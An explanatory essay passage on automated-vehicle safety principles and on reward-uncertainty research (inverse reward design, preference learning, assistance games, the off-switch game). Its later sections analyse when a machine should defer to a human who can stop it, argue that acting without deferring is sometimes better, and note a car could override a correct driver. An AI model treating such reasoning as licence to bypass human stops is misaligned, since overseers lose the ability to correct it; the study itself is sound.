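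The UK government published ten draft safety principles in June 2026, in the consultation document *Automated vehicles* (2026). Cars should, for example, obey traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards in good time, behave predictably and avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users. The principles are not yet in force. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that the final statement should go to Parliament for approval in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027.

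When the government asked for evidence, no clear definition of "careful and competent" emerged. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, who studied public attitudes for the department, also found that the benchmark lacked one. The government does say that it means a higher standard than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific definition for automated lane-keeping systems, based on the skill a driver needs to qualify for training as a driving examiner.

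The British government considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early deployments will be too small to show whether a car meets such a target, and collision figures arrive only after the government has decided whether to allow the car on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly estimated that showing a car to be a thousand times safer than a human driver would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that the test would have to restart after any change to the planning software. The British draft instead describes behaviour that examiners can check before a car is allowed on the road.

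The main advantage of words is that they can cover situations nobody foresaw. An examiner can judge that a car passed a cyclist too closely for the road and weather, even if no document gives a distance. But an engineer cannot work out from the words whether a car should follow at 24 metres or 43, and the draft does not rank its principles. If a car can give a cyclist enough room only by illegally crossing a solid line, the principle about traffic law may conflict with the one about protecting vulnerable road users. The manufacturer's software will still set a following distance and resolve such conflicts, but the public may not see the numbers and priorities it uses.

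People may also apply the same words differently to machines. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, presented 967 US trial judges with accidents involving either a self-driving car or a human driver. The judges held the self-driving car more responsible for an identical accident and awarded more compensation for identical injuries. British judges may decide differently, but the result suggests that a manufacturer cannot assume it will be enough for its car to drive as well as a careful person.

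Regulators could do better by keeping the general "careful and competent" standard for unusual situations and publishing the braking assumptions, the minimum clearance for cyclists and the order of the main safety rules. Some of the published values would turn out to be wrong, but outsiders could find the mistakes by reading a document instead of investigating a crash.

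## Machines that treat the stated objective as evidence

Publishing a rule lets outsiders look for its mistakes, but a car will still follow the rule exactly as written. Some researchers, many of them roboticists at Berkeley, have tried to build machines that treat a written objective as evidence of what its designer wanted. Such a machine would account for the possibility that the designer forgot something.

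### Vehicles in the research agendas of 2015 and 2016

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, listed open problems in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. One was how an autonomous vehicle should weigh a small chance of injuring somebody against a near-certain, large material loss. The damaged delivery drone with expensive cargo poses the same problem. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) repeated the question in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* and asked whether national standards should settle it. Their article was the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures.

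Both documents distinguish verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). Verification proves that the machine's behaviour will meet certain requirements if its surroundings meet certain assumptions, as in the previous section's proof about following distances. A verified machine can still do harm if an assumption is false, as on an unexpectedly wet road, or if the requirement is wrong. Russell and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a requirement right, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

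*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, divides the work differently, into value specification and error tolerance. Value specification makes it easier to write down the intended goal, and error tolerance makes a system avoid serious harm even when the written goal is somewhat wrong. A ranked rulebook is an attempt at value specification. A car that slows down when it meets something its objective does not cover is an example of error tolerance.

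One of their eight research topics is how a system could detect that its training data do not settle a case, and then ask a person. They illustrate it with a well-known parable about a classifier that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones but had learned to recognise the weather, because all the Soviet tanks in its training pictures stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. A better system would have detected that its training pictures included no Soviet tanks on a cloudy day.

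### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied a similar idea to objectives. A designer usually writes a reward function with certain situations in mind, so the function is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations but poor evidence of what they want in others.

Let $\phi(\xi)$ be the list of measured attributes of a trip $\xi$, and let $w$ be a list of weights, so that the trip's reward is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. The designer writes the weights $\tilde w$ after considering the test environment $\tilde M$. The probability that the true weights are $w$ is then

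$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior probability of the weights $w$, before anyone reads the designer's function, and $\tilde\phi$ is the average list of attributes of the behaviour that function produces in the test environment. The product $w^\top\tilde\phi$ measures how good that behaviour would be if $w$ were the true weights. The parameter $\beta$ is higher for a more reliable designer. The term $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every function the designer could have written, so a set of weights does not become more probable just by rating all behaviour highly.

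Suppose a team tests a car on roads where it can take a five-minute route with 100 metres of gravel or a seven-minute paved route, and the team's reward function sends it along the paved one. Each minute costs 1 point. Gravel may cost nothing, or it may cost 0.05 points a metre. If it costs nothing, the paved route is worth −7 and the gravel route −5. Assume that half of all possible reward functions lead to each route. With $\beta = 1$, the chance that the designer would write one leading to the paved route is

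$$\frac{e^{-7}}{e^{-7}+e^{-5}} \approx 0.12.$$

If gravel costs 0.05 points a metre, the gravel route is worth −10 and the chance is about 0.95. Starting from even odds, the car should raise its probability that gravel matters to about 89 percent.

None of the test roads was flooded, so both routes contain zero metres of standing water and the weight on water cancels out of the formula. The car's uncertainty about that weight should therefore stay the same, even if the designer's function explicitly sets it to zero, because the tests would have gone the same way with any other weight.

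Now the car comes to a road under 20 metres of standing water. Driving through takes 10 minutes and a detour takes 16.

| Penalty per metre of water | Probability | Flooded road | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | −10 | −16 |
| 0.1 | 45% | −12 | −16 |
| 1 | 10% | −30 | −16 |

A car that takes the written function literally drives into the water. So does a car that averages over the three possibilities, since the flooded road is worth −12.9 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead choose the trip with the best worst case,

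$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w}\ w^\top\phi(\xi),$$

where the minimum covers a sample of plausible weights. This car takes the detour. Whether six minutes is a reasonable price depends on the figures in the table. If deep water could drown the rider, the last penalty should be far higher than 1, and the average would favour the detour too.

The researchers tested the method on a grid called Lavaland. The robot had to reach a target quickly, stay off grass and avoid lava, but the designer had forgotten about lava. The designer's map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while each test map was 5 percent lava. A robot that took the reward literally could go straight through the lava, but one that used the formula and planned for the worst case reliably avoided it.

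In another version, two sensors' readings had always matched during design but differed on lava, which one registered as grass and the other as the target. The cautious robot headed for a target that registered as one on both sensors. The method also worked when the robot had no lava detector and only 50 raw measurements for each square. It did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that first sorted squares into dirt, grass and target. Those labels are not a weighted sum of the raw measurements, so it was harder to find weights that matched the behaviour the designer's reward produced, and to estimate how uncertain those weights were. Road vehicles may face the same problem, because their planners often work from labelled objects, as Uber's did in Tempe.

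Designers can supply more evidence about a single true objective by writing a separate reward function for each environment, as *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car whose designer wrote the reward function with clear weather in mind. A designer who thought of floods could add a function for flooded roads, but this does not help with anything the designer overlooks.

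### Demonstrations and pairwise choices

A machine can also learn from people who never write an objective. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which a person's observed behaviour is close to the best available. Recordings of people driving are the obvious data for cars, but Basu and colleagues found that people often prefer a car that drives more defensively than they do. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) combines demonstrations with questions about preferences, because good demonstrations are hard to get in robotics and each answer about preferences reveals little.

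Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, relied on choices alone. Their software showed people two short simulated trips that began in the same situation, and asked which they preferred. The reward had five attributes: staying on the road, keeping to a lane, speed, heading and distance from another car. The method assumes that people usually choose the trip with the higher reward, but make more mistakes when the two are close:

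$$P(\text{choose } A) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}.$$

Suppose a passenger is choosing between trips A and B. If the passenger cares mainly about speed, A is better by 2 points and the passenger would choose it with probability 0.88. If the passenger cares mainly about keeping a distance, B is better by 1 point and the probability of choosing A is 0.27. If both priorities were equally likely beforehand, a choice of A raises the probability that the passenger cares mainly about speed from 50 to about 77 percent.

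One answer carries at most one bit of information, so ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities. The software therefore looked for pairs of trips where either answer would rule out a large share of the remaining weights. It could also generate situations that rarely occur on real roads, including choices between two bad outcomes.

With a simulated user whose true weights were known, this method approached those weights faster than methods that picked situations at random or chose questions from a fixed list. The researchers then asked real people ten questions each. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) reports that the participants preferred driving based on the learned weights to driving based on altered ones. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, which Sadigh explains by the limited attributes and simulator. Everyone's weights also started at the same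 reference values, and ten answers may not have moved them far. The study therefore shows that people can teach a simulated car something sensible in a few minutes, but leaves open whether the car learned how their preferences differed.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent result on a physical machine comes from Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*. They found that hand-written rewards for drone acrobatics agreed with human judgement only 60.7 percent of the time, where guessing would give about 50 percent. Their method trains several reward models on people's choices and treats disagreement between the models as uncertainty. If $\mu$ is the average predicted reward of a flight and $\sigma$ is its uncertainty, the probability that somebody prefers flight 1 is

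$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 2 points gives a probability of 92 percent if each $\sigma$ is 1, but only 68 percent if each is 3.

Policies trained this way in simulation flew a real 220-gram drone through repeated loops and a vertical figure of eight. In simulation they reached 88.4 percent of the score of a policy trained directly on the hand-written reward, while the standard preference method reached 55.2 percent. In tests like this, a program made the choices by picking the flight that the hand-written reward scored higher. The 88.4 percent therefore measures how well the method recovers a known objective, not how much people liked the flying.

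During training, the method gives the drone extra reward for flying in ways the models disagree about, because those flights are the most informative. The lava robot instead avoided whatever it was unsure of. Seeking out uncertainty is harmless in a simulator, but a drone should not do it above a crowd.

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) used people's ratings of driving in rare situations as part of a reward. The trained model scored higher than the human drivers' 8.13, but it was tested on the same scenes whose ratings had supplied the reward, so this result mainly shows that training raised the score. The model also improved on scenes it had not trained on, and in a separate closed-loop simulator, the training halved how often the car left the road. The simulator result is better evidence of safer driving because it depends on where the car went, not on people's ratings.

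Asking people takes time. For one of the comparison methods in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026), three participants answered 2,000 questions in about ten hours. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes sources of feedback that require less labour. One system learns from the moments when an expert took over from the car. Another uses a model that interprets images and text to choose between trips, but then no person has expressed a preference.

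Developers can also skip the questions and have a language model write the reward function. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tested two such methods in simulation and found collision rates of 0.767 and 0.930. Both were baselines for the paper's own method and may have been tuned less carefully, but tuning alone can't easily explain rates that high.

### Assistance games

The methods so far treat the person as a source of data. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models the person and the robot as partners in a game, now often called an assistance game. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the person knows, so the robot has a reason to learn $\theta$ and the person has a reason to teach it.

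In one example, a person makes two items and a robot then makes many more. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, so the person values the two almost equally. Working alone, the person should make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two paperclips may conclude that the person wants paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, the robot can infer that both matter and make 50 of each, worth 50. The robot's output is then worth 3.2 more, which outweighs the 0.04 the person gives up by not making two paperclips.

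A car's owner might wait behind a cyclist for longer than necessary to show the car that clearance matters more than time. If the car treated this as ordinary driving, it would infer that the owner never minds waiting. It can learn the right lesson only if it allows that the owner might be teaching it.

These games are hard to solve because the planning problem has a hidden state for every combination of situation and possible reward. With 10,000 situations and 1,000 possible rewards, there are 10 million hidden states. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presented a method that made larger games solvable, including a cooking task, but described it as still far from handling the continuous, high-dimensional real world.

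### The off-switch game

A machine that is unsure of its objective may have a reason to let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to allow it. Switching off is worth 0 to the person, and acting is worth $U$, which the robot does not know.

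If the person always decides correctly and waiting is free, proposing the action is never worse than the other two choices. Its advantage over the better of them is

$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\ \ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}.$$

If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, acting is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. An ideal person allows the good case and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 9, and $\Delta$ is 5. If the robot were certain that the action was good, $\Delta$ would be zero, so the reason to defer comes entirely from the robot's uncertainty.

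Real people miss things, and waiting takes time. Let $q$ be the probability that the person stops the bad case, and $d$ the cost of the delay. Deferring is then worth

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (1-q)(-50) - d = 4 + 5q - d,$$

which is better than acting only if $d < 5q$.

| Situation | $q$ | $d$ | Value of deferring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped behind a broken-down van, with an attentive remote assistant | 0.9 | 1 | 7.5 | Defer |
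| Behind the same van, with an assistant who approves nearly everything | 0.1 | 1 | 3.5 | Act |
| Merging onto a motorway, with a driver who has two seconds to respond | 0.2 | 3 | 2 | Act |
| Merging, with a driver who never errs but answers after the gap has closed | 1 | 6 | 3 | Act |

Even a perfect supervisor adds only 5 points here, so deferring is the worse choice whenever the delay loses more than that. When seconds matter, $d$ rises quickly, and $q$ stays low because a hurried person has little time to understand the situation. Uber's silent one-second delay in Tempe had a high $d$ and almost no effect on $q$.

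The formula still overstates the value of deferring because it assumes the person never blocks a good action. If the person blocks each good action with probability $r$, the value falls by $9r$. An assistant who blocks 90 percent of bad actions and half of good ones adds no value, even with no delay.

It also treats being switched off as harmless. If stopping in a live traffic lane loses 30 points, preventing the bad case saves only 20 points instead of 50, and deferring is worth $4 + 2q - d$. For a drone in the air, switching off could be worse than the action it prevents.

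Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do allow for human error. In their model, the person permits the action with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\eta}},$$

where a larger $\eta$ means a less reliable person. With no delay, deferring in the example is worth about 6.5 if $\eta$ is 10, but only 3.6 if $\eta$ is 50. The paper's own illustration is a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch.

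Although an overconfident machine is hard to correct, the researchers also warn against making a machine as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and kinds of human error, and criticises the original assumptions about both as typically unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) notes that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what an irrational person wants. A car that misjudges its driver's reliability could therefore override a driver who was right.

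### Objectives outside the list

All these methods compare hypotheses that somebody has supplied. If the list in the flood example had stopped at 0.1 points a metre, even the worst-case planner would have driven into the water. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the problem in *Inverse Reward Design*. If their robot recorded terrain only as red, green and blue values, no simple weighting of those values would probably represent the true objective well.

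One reply is to let the machine learn new attributes. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) added an attribute learned by a neural network to the hand-written ones in a driving task, and predicted people's choices better. But the network learns only from the trips people compare. If none of those trips includes a blocked bicycle lane, the network cannot learn from people's answers that blocking one is bad, and strong optimisation is likely to sacrifice an attribute that everybody left out.

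Sadigh offers a different kind of protection, for a car that uses a learned reward to predict what another driver will do. If the learned reward may be wrong by up to $\delta$ for any trip, the other driver might choose any action whose learned reward is within $2\delta$ of the best. Suppose braking has a learned reward of 10, holding speed has 8.5, and $\delta$ is 1. The car should then be safe even if the other driver holds speed. Engineers could test a car's own objective in a similar way, by looking for harmful trips with rewards almost as high as the best. They would still need a good estimate of $\delta$. Sadigh's method estimates it by asking people more questions, so it can miss errors in situations that nobody asks about.

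### Mistaken answers and disagreement

A machine can reduce the effect of random mistakes by collecting more answers. If people answer a question correctly 75 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of 25 answers will be right more than 99 percent of the time. But people also share mistakes. If most of them underestimate how much farther a car travels before stopping from 30 mph than from 20, more answers will make the machine more confident in a speed that is too high. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer covers only simple, independent errors, and they suggest studying systematic ones.

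Disagreement is harder to handle because people can disagree without anyone being mistaken. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer that a car pass a cyclist closely and 40 percent prefer that it wait. Under the choice formula above, the car learns that passing is better by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4 points. It would learn the same from a 60–40 split if everybody were nearly indifferent. But the 60 percent might be riders who save a few seconds, and the 40 percent cyclists who are afraid of being hit.

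Recording who gave each answer would let designers tell the two groups apart, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give each. The original assistance game has one person, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a group with competing objectives only as an interesting extension. For vehicles, competing objectives are the ordinary case, since every such trip involves both a rider and a cyclist. A sensible compromise would be to learn what is comfortable from riders and set the protection of bystanders as a constraint.

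### When caution is dangerous

A machine that avoids anything unfamiliar will also avoid harmless things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. In traffic, braking unexpectedly may cause a crash. Suppose each of 1,000 cars drives 300 km a day and brakes to a stop for something unfamiliar every 100 km. The fleet makes 3,000 such stops a day, and if one in 1,000 causes a rear-end collision, there are three collisions a day.

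When a worst-case planner is very uncertain, its behaviour depends on what it treats as neutral, with a reward of zero. If that is the starting position, the robot tends to stay where it is, which would be a problem on a motorway. *Inverse Reward Design* compared several options and got the best results by setting the average behaviour from the design environment to zero, which makes the robot fall back on familiar behaviour. A car would then keep driving much as it did on the test roads, which is better than stopping dead in a fast lane but could be too fast in thick fog.

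It is better for the machine to ask questions before it urgently needs the answers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the machine ask its designer to choose between possible reward functions, which can happen long before a trip. An operator could also collect unfamiliar scenes from the whole fleet, have people review them overnight, and send the answers to every car. Reviewing 3,000 scenes at 30 seconds each would take 25 hours of work, and many of the scenes would be repeats.

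Some situations will still be new to the fleet. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) describes a simulated car that can ask questions while driving on a crowded highway, with a setting that controls how readily it asks. The car generally drove worse when it asked fewer questions. A simulated expert supplied the answers, so the experiment does not show how well this would work with a passenger who needs several seconds to look up. When the car must act before a passenger could answer, it needs a cautious default that suits traffic, such as slowing gradually and leaving more room.

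### Did vehicles motivate this research?

Vehicles clearly motivated the work on pairwise choices. Sadigh's thesis is mainly about semi-autonomous driving, and the researchers asked people in the experiments how they wanted a car to drive. Anca Dragan worked on that study, assistance games and the off-switch game. In *Anca Dragan Interview* (Conn, 2017), she says wrong assumptions about people had already caused problems in robotics. Robots' rules for moving had left people out, and methods for learning from demonstrations had assumed that people demonstrate perfectly.

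The more theoretical work draws less on vehicles. Taylor and colleagues open with an AI system that searches for a cure for Parkinson's disease, and want methods that will work for systems much more capable than today's. The Future of Life Institute's survey describes vehicles as a test-bed for handing control between people and machines, but suggests that ethical rules that people write directly are sufficient for self-driving cars and would be much harder to write for a superintelligence. The paper on assistance games mentions self-driving cars in a list of uses, but its worked example is about office supplies.

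The Berkeley Deep Drive Center partly funded the off-switch paper, but the paper begins with Alan Turing's suggestion that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power, and the car with the toddler is only one example. That may explain why its payoff table has no penalty for waiting. An engineer who had started from a moving car would probably have included one.
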